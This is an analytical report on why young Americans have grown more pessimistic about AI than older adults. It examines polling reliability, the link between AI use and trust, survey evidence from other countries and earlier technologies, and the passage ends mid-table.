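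YouGov also uses matching. For a March 2026 poll, it used matching to cut 1,092 respondents to 1,000 (UMass Lowell, 2026). But matching doesn't correct for a 45-year-old who says he is 22, because he will match a 22-year-old. If the sample has few young people, weighting can then magnify the error by counting him several times.

Checks for fraudulent responses also have to be switched on. In March 2026 the Bible Society, a British charity, withdrew a report of a religious revival after YouGov found fraudulent responses in its 2024 survey, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. Mbakwe's *'Frustrating and disappointing'* reports that YouGov blamed human error for leaving several quality controls inactive. The withdrawn report's most striking claim was that monthly churchgoing among people aged 18–24 had risen from 4% to 16%, figures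 that Fowle recalls in the magazine Premier Christianity. The large sample of 13,146 adults didn't prevent the problem, because adding respondents from the same source doesn't lower the share who are bogus.

Both of these failures show that when YouGov's checks fail, the errors appear in its results for young people. They aren't evidence that its 2026 polls on AI have the same fault, because YouGov had loosened or omitted its usual checks in both cases.

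### How much could insincere answers explain?

A simple model puts a limit on the effect. Let *b* be the share of a group's respondents who are bogus, and suppose that all of them give the affirmative answer. Then

observed share = (1 − *b*) × true share + *b*.

The increase over the true share is *b* × (1 − true share), so contamination inflates support most when few people hold the view. With *b* at 15%, the rate of yea-saying that Pew found in 2023, support for a belief that 3% of young people hold would appear to be 18%, while support for one that 80% hold would appear to be only 83%.

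In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, twice the share among those 65 and older. Suppose the true figure for young adults was also 30%. With *b* = 0.15, the rate Pew measured, the model gives an observed figure of 0.85 × 30 + 15, or about 40%, so insincere answers would explain about 10 of the 30 points between the two groups. To explain the whole gap, *b* would have to be (60 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30), or about 0.43.

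A bogus share of 43% is conceivable, because Rivers said that about half of the young respondents in the Holocaust poll should have been excluded, and YouGov conducted that poll only eight months later. But bogus respondents don't all give the affirmative answer. Let *s* be the share who do, so that the last term becomes *b* × *s*. If half of the young sample was bogus and Pew's figures were correct, *s* was about 37% for the Holocaust question and 73% for opposition to abortion. If those values applied to the extinction poll, with half of the young respondents again bogus and true concern at 30%, observed concern would be between 34% and 52%. Even that much contamination would leave some of the gap unexplained.

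The model assumes that the sincere panellists are typical of all young people, that *b* is their share after weighting, and that the oldest group contained no bogus respondents. If that group did contain some, their answers raised the older figure too, and contamination explains less of the gap.

The model closely fits the results on data centres. If Annenberg's figures for young adults are right and 26% of YouGov's young respondents answered "support" regardless, YouGov should have found 32% in support, 52% opposed and 16% undecided. It found 32%, 50% and 18%. But 26% is well above the rates of yea-saying that Pew measured and far above anything YouGov has acknowledged in 2026. Real people who favour data centres would also produce these figures. Young people who join survey panels for rewards spend time online and may be more comfortable with technology than others their age, and fraud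 checks would not remove them.

Yea-saying also doesn't explain some results from opt-in polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, young adults were much less likely than the oldest group to support a bill requiring safety tests (46% against 83%). Bogus respondents who said yes to everything would have raised young adults' figure. Random answers would have lowered it, but if young adults' true support had been 83% and a quarter of them had answered by tossing a coin, the poll would still have shown about 75% support.

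### Random samples disagree too

Fox News, Annenberg and Quinnipiac all draw random samples, but only Fox News found a clear age gap on regulation among people with an opinion. The most likely reason is wording, since Fox News asked about urgency and the other two asked whether government does enough. Fox News also made people choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, and a forced choice can reveal a difference between people who want both.

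Fox News surveyed only registered voters, which could also contribute to the disagreement. If a third of young adults were unregistered, and their views differed by 20 points from those of registered young adults, a poll of registered voters and a poll of all adults would differ by about 7 points for that age group even if both were accurate.

Interview mode may also matter. Quinnipiac's interviewers speak to people by telephone, while Annenberg's panel answers online. People tend to favour the first answers in a list they read and the last answers in a list they hear. Some are also less willing to admit ignorance or fear to an interviewer than in an online survey. These effects could differ by age, but measuring them would take an experiment that asked similar people the same question by telephone and online.

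Loosely held opinions are more sensitive to all of this. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers about local data centres was 0.55. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Opposition in the whole sample rose by 12 points between the surveys, so polls taken months apart could also disagree because people changed their minds.

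Random samples also have trouble with young people, who are among the most reluctant to take part. Undark describes a recruitment round in which Pew wrote to 13,500 addresses and heard back from around 4,000. Pew deliberately invited only a quarter of those who replied, and gained 933 new panel members. Young people who answer such a letter may be more dutiful or gloomier than their friends. Annenberg's two results on data centres also amount to little more than one piece of evidence, because so many people took part in both surveys. True support among young adults could be above 8%, but a figure anywhere near 32% would be surprising.

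Small groups produce false gaps by chance, too. Even if no real age gap exists on any of 20 questions, a pollster who breaks them all down by age should expect one gap to pass the usual test for statistical significance. That gap is the most likely to make the news. Rivers told Undark that the polls that get reported are the outliers.

### A rule for weighing a reported age gap

A reported age gap is credible if it appears in a random sample, exceeds about 11 points (for groups of two or three hundred people), and remains when the undecided are left out. Even then, it applies only to the question people answered. If the gap comes only from an opt-in panel, the figure for older people is more reliable than the figure for the young, which is most suspect when the young seem to hold a rare opinion or to agree with everything.

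## Why are the heaviest-using age groups not the most trusting?

Young adults use AI much more than older adults, and frequent users tend to be more hopeful about it. Yet adults under 30 expect worse from AI than people over 65 do, so something else must be making them pessimistic and outweighing any effect of use. People who trust AI want fewer restrictions on it, but using AI is only weakly linked to opposing restrictions.

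There used to be good evidence that young people trust AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that younger people, men and the better educated were more positive about AI whatever it was used for.

### Who uses AI most?

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans how they use chatbots. These are the percentages in each age group, with the 2024 figures for comparison:

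| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ever use chatbots, 2024 | 55 | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| Ever use chatbots, 2026 | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Use them daily | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Use them for work (employed adults) | 41 | 43 | 29 | 18 |
| Use them for emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Very or extremely confident using them | 31 | 23 | 12 | 6 |

The share of people who had ever used a chatbot was 43 percentage points higher in the youngest group than in the oldest in both years. People aged 30–49 have nearly caught up with the young, and are at least as likely to use chatbots every day. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), a probability-based survey of 1,437 adults from the previous summer, also found that people under 30 used AI more than older adults. At least half of those under 30 had used it to search for information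 or to brainstorm.

People don't always use AI by choice. In a Rutgers opt-in survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026, reported in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Young adults may also use it less when they have no coursework. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share of people aged 18–29 who said they used AI almost every day fell from 25% in February and March to 14% in June and July, when most students are on holiday. It also fell by 5 or 6 points in the older groups, so holidays can't be the whole reason.

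### Do people who use AI expect better of it?

On the whole they do. In its summer survey, Annenberg divided people into non-users, who hadn't used AI in the past month, light users, who had used it up to a few times, and heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. These are the percentages who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years:

| Effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
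| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Education and skills | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| The environment | 54 | 47 | 46 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Employment and jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |

Heavy users were 25 percentage points less likely than non-users to expect harm to the country, but they were as likely to expect a negative effect as a positive one (29% each). They were just as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy. Using AI may show people that it can explain a maths problem, but it gives them no reason to expect employers to keep hiring. On the environment, where the young and the old disagree most, heavy users and non-users differed by only 8 points.

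The same pattern appears within a single generation. In Gallup's early 2026 survey of people aged 14–29, 44% of daily AI users said AI excited them, compared with 4% of those who never use it. Non-users were more likely to say it made them angry, at 59% compared with 18% of daily users. Everyone surveyed was young, so differences between old and young people can't explain these figures.

People who dislike AI may avoid it, so these surveys don't show that using AI makes people like it. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), majorities of non-users cited privacy and the risk of inaccurate answers as reasons for not using chatbots, though the most common major reason was lack of interest. Some of these non-users had presumably made up their minds about AI before they had used it much.

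Regular use does not keep people enthusiastic about AI either. Among daily users in Gallup's survey, the share who felt excited fell by 18 points in a year and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11, although Generation Z as a whole used AI about as much as before. Daily users remained much more positive than non-users, but their views worsened along with those of other young people.

### How a group can use AI more and like it less

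If users are more hopeful than non-users, and young people are more likely to be users, it seems to follow that young people should be more hopeful. It doesn't. Imagine 100 young people, 70 of whom use AI, and 100 old people, 25 of whom do. This invented table shows how many in each group expect AI to harm the country:

| | Users | Non-users | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | 28 of 70 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 49 of 100 (49%) |
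| Old | 5 of 25 (20%) | 30 of 75 (40%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

Users are less pessimistic than non-users among both the young and the old. But the young are more pessimistic than the old whether or not they are users, and this difference is large enough to make the young more pessimistic overall, even though many more of them are users.

If using AI caused optimism, heavy use among the young would be lowering their pessimism. Suppose that only 25 of the 100 young people used AI, and that 40% of users and 70% of non-users still expected harm. Then about 63 of the 100 would expect harm (25 × 0.40 + 75 × 0.70), and the gap between young and old would be 28 points instead of 14. If optimism causes people to use AI, and not the other way around, reducing use would not change their views and the gap would stay at 14.

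A similar calculation with Annenberg's summer figures shows how little use can explain. In the youngest group, 15% were non-users, 48% light users and 37% heavy users. In the oldest group, the shares were 34%, 45% and 21%. If age made no difference beyond use, the expected shares predicting harm to the country would be

youngest: (0.15 × 54) + (0.48 × 40) + (0.37 × 29) ≈ 38%

oldest: (0.34 × 54) + (0.45 × 40) + (0.21 × 29) ≈ 42%.

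The young were 17 points more pessimistic than the old (47% against 30%), although based on their heavier use alone they should have been about 4 points less pessimistic. Something other than use must account for the difference of about 21 points.

### Does optimism make people less cautious?

In an experiment within their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. People who saw AI as less risky had a weaker preference for proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. But respondents on average also gave favourable ratings to rules designed to promote innovation, so people who want AI to advance may still want it regulated.

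Frequent AI users are only slightly less cautious about AI than other people. Heavy users in Annenberg's summer survey were only 8 points less likely than non-users to say "too little". In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI. Since daily users made up 27% of the sample and half of all adults were worried, about 51% of everyone else must have been worried.

Daily AI users do trust AI companies more than other people do. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 44% of daily users said they would trust an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress on how to regulate AI, while 34% would trust the member of Congress more. Among all adults, the figures were 26% and 34%. Heavy users may therefore want rules but be more willing to let companies shape them.

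In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a six-month pause on some AI development. They were also more likely to oppose one, because far fewer of them were unsure.

The extinction figures came from an opt-in panel, where bogus respondents may claim both to use AI often and to fear it. But for insincere "concerned" answers to have raised frequent users' figure from 37% to 63%, about 41% of those users would have to be bogus. They would also have raised frequent users' concern about nuclear weapons from 69%, the level among people who never use AI, to about 82%. The actual figure was 70%, so insincere answers probably don't explain the whole difference. Age may explain some of it,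 since young people were the most likely both to use AI and to report fear of extinction.

### Risk and trust in one study

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of what leads Americans to support restrictions. It uses a survey of 1,099 U.S. adults conducted from May to July 2023. The respondents came from several online panels, in proportions that matched the population on age, gender, race, education, income and region.

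People rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Three statements measured support for slowing AI down, through public campaigns or government regulation. Three more measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for banning, both a little above the midpoint of 4. A third set measured the perceived risk of human extinction and of harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations.

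Bullock and colleagues then ran regressions in three steps. They began with demographic traits, political orientation and exposure to AI, then added trust in government, in AI companies and in AI itself, and finally added perceived risk. The coefficients below are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.50 means that two people who differ by one standard deviation on that trait, but are alike on the others in the model, differ by half a standard deviation in their support.

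| Predictor | Slowing, step 1 | Slowing, step 2 | Slowing, step 3 | Banning, step 1 | Banning, step 2 | Banning, step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Trust in government | | 0.23 | 0.16 | | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | | −0.27 | −0.14 | | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI itself | | −0.37 | −0.18 | | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | 0.49 | | | 0.59 |
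| Variation explained (%) | 8 | 28 | 46 | 6 | 20 | 46 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for both kinds of restriction. People who trusted AI and its makers were less supportive of restrictions, while people who trusted government to regulate AI were more supportive, probably because they expected the rules to work.

Older people were slightly more supportive of both slowing and banning. If a standard deviation of age was about 18 years, a 74-year-old would have scored about half a point higher than a similar 20-year-old on the seven-point scale of support for slowing AI. This difference vanished when Bullock and colleagues compared people with the same level of trust, most likely because older people trusted AI and its makers less. It returned when they compared people who matched on both trust and perceived risk. That would happen if older people saw less risk than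 younger people who trusted AI equally, and YouGov did find that spring that older people were less afraid of extinction. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found in seven countries that, among people who saw equal risk in AI, older people were more supportive of regulating it.

The study also helps explain how frequent users can trust AI and still be cautious. People with more exposure to AI, measured by both their use of it and how often they came across news and stories about it, tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.49) but saw only slightly less risk in it (−0.11). Trust in AI had a correlation of −0.46 with support for slowing it down. If exposure affected support only through trust, the correlation between exposure and support would be 0.49 × −0.46, or about −0.23. The actual figure was −0.21. This correlation is weak even though the other two are moderately strong, because many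 people who use AI don't trust it and many who trust it still want it slowed.

(In the full model for slowing, the printed coefficient for exposure is 0.16. That is probably a misprint, since both it and its test statistic are identical to those for trust in government. A second version of the model gives −0.03.)

Respondents who tend to agree with any statement could have distorted some of these results. The survey measured perceived risk, support for bans and trust in AI by agreement with statements, so these respondents would make the link between risk and support for bans look stronger than it is, and the link between trust and opposition to bans look weaker. The bigger limitation is that the data are from mid-2023, when young adults were still much less concerned about AI in daily life than older adults. The age result might be different today.

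### What makes young adults gloomier?

Distrust of technology companies, followed by a poor market for first jobs, remains the most plausible explanation. Researchers have tested only part of this explanation with controls, that is, by comparing people who were alike in other measured ways. No known study has used controls to explain young adults' pessimism about AI itself.

The best-supported explanation is distrust of technology companies. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* describes a survey in which 2,370 people answered questions about Amazon, Facebook and Google in 2018 and again in 2021. Confidence fell furthest among the youngest fifth. Every older age group was more confident in 2021 than people aged 18–29 when the researchers compared people with the same confidence in 2018 and the same party, education, race, gender and social media use, among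 other things.

In the same analysis, social media users were more likely than others to have gained confidence in the companies. So an age group that had grown up with these products trusted their makers least, even though using them went with more trust, as in the invented table about AI. This distrust also seems fairly specific. In a Gallup survey reported by CNN (2024), adults of all ages had similar doubts about Congress, the presidency and the Supreme Court, but young adults were more likely than the public as a whole to have little confidence in large technology companies, the police and the military.

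But this distrust predates the recent turn against AI, so it cannot explain that turn on its own. It also does not clearly lead to support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who distrusted AI companies were more supportive of slowing AI down, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation in the seven countries they studied.

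Entry-level hiring fits the timing better, but this explanation is still conjecture. Zach Hrynowski of Gallup, who suggested it, told Axios that the oldest members of Generation Z, who are the most likely to be in the job market, are also the angriest about AI. In a Harvard poll of adults under 30 in November 2025, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, according to SAN's *Americans under 30 are facing strain and distrust in institutions*. Stewart and Tanner (2026) point out in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI* that companies may be blaming AI for layoffs with other causes, but graduates hear the same announcements either way.

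People aged 30–49 worry more than younger adults about losing their own jobs to AI, yet they are a little less pessimistic about its effect on the country. Fear of never starting a career may be worse than fear of losing an existing job, but nobody has compared the two.

Schools and creative work are a weaker explanation. Young people do worry about both. Stewart and Tanner cite a Pew survey in which 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, about 20 points more than among people 65 and older. But these worries are part of the pessimism more than a cause of it. If experience of AI in the classroom were the cause, school pupils should be the most worried, and they aren't. In Gallup's survey, 56% of pupils and 48% of adults in Generation Z used AI at least weekly. Yet Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence*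 (2026) reports that 74% of the pupils thought AI was likely to make learning harder, compared with 83% of the adults. Perhaps people notice what they failed to learn only after they leave school.

The political make-up of the age groups explains very little of the gap between them. Democrats were 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the country in Annenberg's summer survey. Even if the youngest group had 30 points more Democrats and 30 points fewer Republicans than the oldest, that would account for only 1.5 points (0.30 × 5) of the 17-point gap. Party also explains little of the recent change, although Republicans are now more confident in AI than Democrats. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026 the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. In a group with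 37% Democrats and 26% Republicans, the mix that Axios' *Youth poll* found among people aged 18–34, those shifts would lower overall confidence by less than 2 points.

Women are more negative than men about AI's future, according to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026), and Bullock and colleagues found them more supportive of restrictions even after controls. Women also live longer, so they make up a larger share of the oldest group than of the youngest, which should make the oldest group more negative. Gender could explain the age gap only if young women were far more negative than both young men and older women.

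General gloom may add to young people's pessimism about AI, but no one has yet measured how much. Edwards-Levy reports in *Americans under 30 are ‘under profound strain’ and deeply mistrust institutions* that 57% of the young adults in the Harvard poll thought the country was on the wrong track, while 13% thought it was heading in the right direction. Cyrus Beschloss, whose company ran the Axios poll, said its respondents were negative about both parties, the president and the economy, and that AI was an easy thing to blame, though 71% of them were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. Both polls surveyed only young people, so they can't show that the young are gloomier than the old.

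Young adults have also heard more about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of those 65 and older. Having heard more makes people more likely to hold an opinion, which explains part of the age gap in surveys where many older people are unsure. It doesn't obviously make their opinion more negative. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users had heard the most about AI and were the least pessimistic. In Bullock and colleagues' first model, which included age and other demographic traits, people with more exposure to AI were slightly less keen to slow it down.

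People who have heard a lot about AI may not have learned much about it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%.

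## Is the pattern the same outside the United States?

In most other countries, young adults were still less worried about AI than older adults in early 2025. No known survey shows young people elsewhere turning against AI as young Americans have, although one recent European result on jobs suggests a similar shift. There is less evidence on how attitudes toward regulation vary by age. The most detailed study, from Germany, found that age made almost no difference to whether people wanted legal rules for AI.

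### Concern in 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares 25 countries using Pew's question about concern and excitement. It draws on surveys of 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and of 5,023 Americans that June. People answered by phone in 13 countries, most of them rich, face to face in ten others, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and through a probability-based panel in Australia.

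In 19 countries, people aged 50 and older were significantly more likely than those aged 18–34 to be more concerned than excited. These are the percentages:

| Country | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50+ | Age gap (18–34 minus 50+) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 18 | 45 | 59 | −41 |
| Brazil | 32 | 52 | 60 | −28 |
| Argentina | 25 | 43 | 51 | −26 |
| Italy | 34 | 41 | 58 | −24 |
| Japan | 14 | 16 | 38 | −24 |
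| Spain | 24 | 41 | 45 | −21 |
| Poland | 24 | 35 | 44 | −20 |
| Mexico | 25 | 38 | 43 | −18 |
| France | 25 | 31 | 42 | −17 |
| Hungary | 23 | 28 | 40 | −17 |
| Australia | 42 | 43 | 57 | −15 |
| Canada | 36 | 37 | 51 | −15 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 35 | 46 | −15 |
| Netherlands | 26 | 23 | 41 | −15 |
| Germany | 20 | 23 | 35 | −15 |
| Israel | 14 | 20 | 29 | −15 |
| Sweden | 24 | 26 | 36 | −12 |
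| South Africa | 26 | 32 | 35 | −9 |
| United States | 47 | 48 | 54 | −7 |

In the other six countries (India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey), the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Young people were not significantly more concerned than older people anywhere.

The American gap was the smallest of the 19 because young Americans were unusually worried. At 47%, they were more concerned than young people in any other country in the table, while older Americans were less concerned than older Australians, Italians, Greeks and Brazilians. The median gap in the other 18 countries was −17 points. That is close to the gaps of −19 and −20 that Pew recorded in the United States in 2023 and 2024, although those earlier gaps were between adults under 30 and people 65 and older. So the United States was fairly typical until about 2024, and then its young people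 became more worried.

Older people's reluctance to answer doesn't explain the gaps. In ten of these countries, including Greece, Brazil and Italy, older adults were less likely than younger ones to answer. Counting people who didn't answer in the total lowers the share who are concerned, and lowers it more among older adults, so leaving them out would widen the gaps. By contrast, on several American questions, leaving out the undecided narrowed or removed the age gap.

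The six countries without a clear gap are among the seven where the fewest people had heard a lot about AI, from 12% in Kenya to 21% in South Korea. The seventh is Mexico, where the gap was −18. People who have barely heard of a technology may not have formed the opinions that divide generations elsewhere. But awareness can't be the whole explanation, since it was nearly as low in Brazil and Argentina, which had two of the widest gaps.

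Young people had heard more about AI than older people in almost every country. In Greece, 68% of those under 35 had heard a lot, compared with 20% of those 50 and older. In many countries, people who had heard a lot were also more likely to be mainly excited, which may partly explain why young people were keener. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But young Americans were no longer enthusiastic by 2026, even though they too have heard more about AI than their elders.

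### Who is missing from online panels?

Face-to-face interviews matter most in poorer countries, where opt-in online panels over-represent urban, educated people. This bias is worst among older people. Young people of many backgrounds use the internet, but the older people who use it enough to join a panel are more likely to be urban and educated. Only 7% of Indonesians aged 50 and older told interviewers they had heard a lot about AI, and an online panel would probably find a much higher figure.

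Online panels can hide a real age gap. Suppose that a fifth of a country's older people are online, and that 30% of them are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 50% of older people who are offline. The true share among older people is 46% (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 50), but an online panel would show 30%. If nearly all young people are online and 30% of them are mainly concerned, the panel would show no age gap, even though the share is 16 points higher among older people.

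Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study found that support for regulation rises with age, but it used online panels in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, which leave out older people who never go online. Their regression compared people with the same education, which corrects for only part of this problem.

Rich countries have a milder version of the same problem. DSIT (2026), the British government's technology department, reports that 95% of UK adults had used the internet in the previous three months, but only 78% of those aged 75–84 and 46% of those 85 and older. An online poll of people "65 and older" therefore leaves out most of the oldest.

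### Hope and fear among British students

British students are much more positive about AI than the British public, but they are also more likely to expect it to cause serious trouble. For King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults and, separately, 1,000 university students in April 2026. These are some of the results, in percentages:

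| | Public | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is positive for humanity | 24 | 43 |
| AI is positive for the UK | 28 | 47 |
| Excited about new job opportunities from AI | 28 | 56 |
| AI is the main reason entry-level vacancies have fallen | 10 | 19 |
| Mass job losses from AI would be worse than a normal recession | 50 | 56 |
| AI will eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest | 22 | 34 |

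The 19-point differences on the first two questions are too large to be due to chance. The results also contrast sharply with those in the United States, where only 11% of adults under 30 in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey that summer expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years. Opinium asked people whether they agreed with a favourable statement, whereas Annenberg asked for a forecast. But the British public was far less favourable than the students in response to the same statement.

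Students were confident in AI even though 60% expected it to make the job market much tougher for them by the time they graduated. Thirty percent would have chosen a different degree.

Students are not representative of everyone under 30, however. In many countries, people with more education are less worried about AI, so young Britons who left school at 18 may be much more pessimistic than students. Among the students, 52% of men thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 39% of women, although even the women were more positive than the public.

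In another British survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 31% of adults preferred humans to make and explain decisions, and this preference increased with age. The research organisation NatCen surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. It used a randomly recruited panel, reached some people by telephone and included extra people with low digital skills, so it should have missed fewer older people than an online poll would. But the preference concerns how institutions should use AI now, so an older person could hold it without worrying about AI's long-run dangers.

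### Has another country seen the American shift?

European surveys from 2024 and 2025 found young people a little more relaxed than older people about AI and work. In a European survey that Euronews (2025) describes, 71% of people aged 15–24 thought new technologies had a positive effect on their job, compared with 61% of those 55 and older, though the question covered more than AI.

CESSDA (2026), a consortium of European data archives, describes a panel survey by the European Social Survey in 11 countries, including the United Kingdom, France, Poland and Finland. Over five waves in 2024 and 2025, about 40% of respondents said AI put their jobs at risk, and younger people felt slightly less at risk than older people. Younger people were also slightly more optimistic about the effect of technological change on society, though some of that difference could be because many older people were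 neutral or uncertain.

A newer survey seems to show the opposite. The European Commission surveyed 18 member states in spring 2026 and found that fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less-educated people, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026).

Young Europeans may have become more worried between the two surveys, as young Americans did. But the results also differ on education. The earlier survey found that highly educated people were among the most likely to feel at risk, at 47%, while the Commission found the most fear among people with less education. Unless opinion reversed on both age and education within about a year, some of the difference probably comes from the surveys themselves, which covered different countries and may have asked different questions. People can also feel that their own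 jobs are safe and still fear that AI will displace other workers.

To detect a shift like the American one, researchers have to ask the same question in the same country more than once and compare age groups each time. Poushter and colleagues' figures for other countries come from one round of interviews, completed by the end of April 2025. Concern among Americans under 30 rose from 47% to 55% between the 2025 survey and the next, so young people elsewhere could also have changed their minds since those interviews.

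The shift is most likely to appear next in Australia and Canada, because their young adults were the most concerned after young Americans. In Australia in 2025, 42% of the youngest group and 57% of the oldest were more concerned than excited, similar to the US figures of 42% and 61% in 2023. This similarity is only suggestive, because the age brackets differ and Australian opinion may not follow the same path.

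### Regulation, and a closer look at Germany

Cross-national polls have covered trust in regulators more than support for regulation. Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In 19 countries, younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust China to do so, and in 10 they were more likely to trust the United States. In Nigeria, for example, 82% of adults under 35 and 65% of those 50 and older trusted the United States.

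In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. Trust in a regulator may be a sign that people are relaxed about AI, so young people's trust doesn't mean that they want stricter rules. Their greater trust in China also fits the American finding that young people care less than older people about keeping AI from rival powers.

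The German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), examines support for regulation more directly. It uses telephone interviews with a random sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and older from the German-speaking population, which the polling firm Forsa conducted for the German government in June 2023. About 90% of respondents thought there should be legal requirements for AI.

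The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram that links survey questions with arrows. An arrow from one question to another means that answers to the first help to predict answers to the second. The questions with arrows pointing to a given question are its parents. The network estimates the probability of any combination of answers by multiplying together one probability for each question:

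P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

For instance, if the only arrows ran from age to voting intention and from voting intention to support for regulation, then

P(age, vote, support) = P(age) × P(vote | age) × P(support | vote).

Knowing a person's age would then help to predict her support only by helping to predict her vote.

Cremaschi and colleagues used a computer to search for the arrows that best fitted the answers, with a penalty for complexity. They ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from an opinion to a person's age. They repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and kept the arrows that recurred often enough. The arrows show which answers go together but don't establish that one causes another.

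In the full network, arrows run from age to income, voting intention, having recently come across AI in the media, and believing that AI will make everyday life easier. No arrow runs directly from age to support for regulation, and the indirect routes are weak. Among left-wing voters, 94% supported legal requirements, compared with 88% of right-wing voters. If one age group had 10 points more left-wing voters and 10 points fewer right-wing voters than another, its support would be only about 0.7 points higher.

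Cremaschi and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in support each question accounts for on its own. This measure, called a Sobol index, is

S = Var(E(Y | X)) ÷ Var(Y),

where Y is support and X is the other question. Their figure for age is 0.5%. With 90% in favour, this means that support in a typical age group differs from the average by about 2 points, since √(0.005 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.02.

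Even that is probably too high. The strongest predictor of support was whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough. This reportedly accounts for 32.9% of the variation, but applying the formula to the study's own table of answers gives about 4.5%. The figures for voting intention and media exposure are also about seven times too high, so the ranking of the predictors stays the same.

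Age mattered more in a second network, which covered only people who saw AI as a risk or both a risk and an opportunity. In that group, 71% of those aged 14–29 thought the planned EU rules were appropriate, compared with 41% of people of all ages, and fewer of the young thought the rules too weak. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that, among people who see the same danger in AI, older people want more regulation. The age difference hardly affects support for having rules at all, because in the full sample 92% of people who found the EU's plans appropriate wanted legal requirements, as did 93% of those who found them too weak.

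The two networks are hard to reconcile. The second, smaller network covers about 63% of the sample, so a 30-point difference within it should also be visible among Germans as a whole. Yet in the full network, age accounts for only 0.6% of the variation in views of the EU rules. Either the full network is missing a real link between age and those views, or the smaller one exaggerates it. About 77% of respondents had not heard of the EU rules before the interview, so many of their opinions were probably loosely held.

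The result on support is more secure, because age groups can't differ much when nine in ten people say yes. But a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how strongly people want rules, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that this differs between young and old.

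## Did earlier technologies divide the generations in the same way?

Earlier technologies did not divide the generations in any consistent way. Young Americans have been more suspicious than older ones of genetically modified food and fracking, about as favourable to nuclear power, and less likely to want more rules for cryptocurrency and social media. They don't generally favour new technology more than older people do, or want it left unregulated.

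### Nuclear power, fracking and wind

Nuclear power is the older technology most like AI, because its opponents fear rare disasters and harm that could last for generations. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 44% of people who opposed new plants gave safety as their main reason, while 14% mentioned toxic waste. If young people were careless about such dangers, they should support nuclear power clearly more than other age groups do.

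They aren't, according to two telephone surveys of about 1,000 randomly chosen adults each, Gallup's *Environment* (2025) and Gallup's *The Environment* (2026). These are the percentages in favour, with two other energy technologies for comparison:

| | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55+ | Age gap (18–34 minus 55+) |
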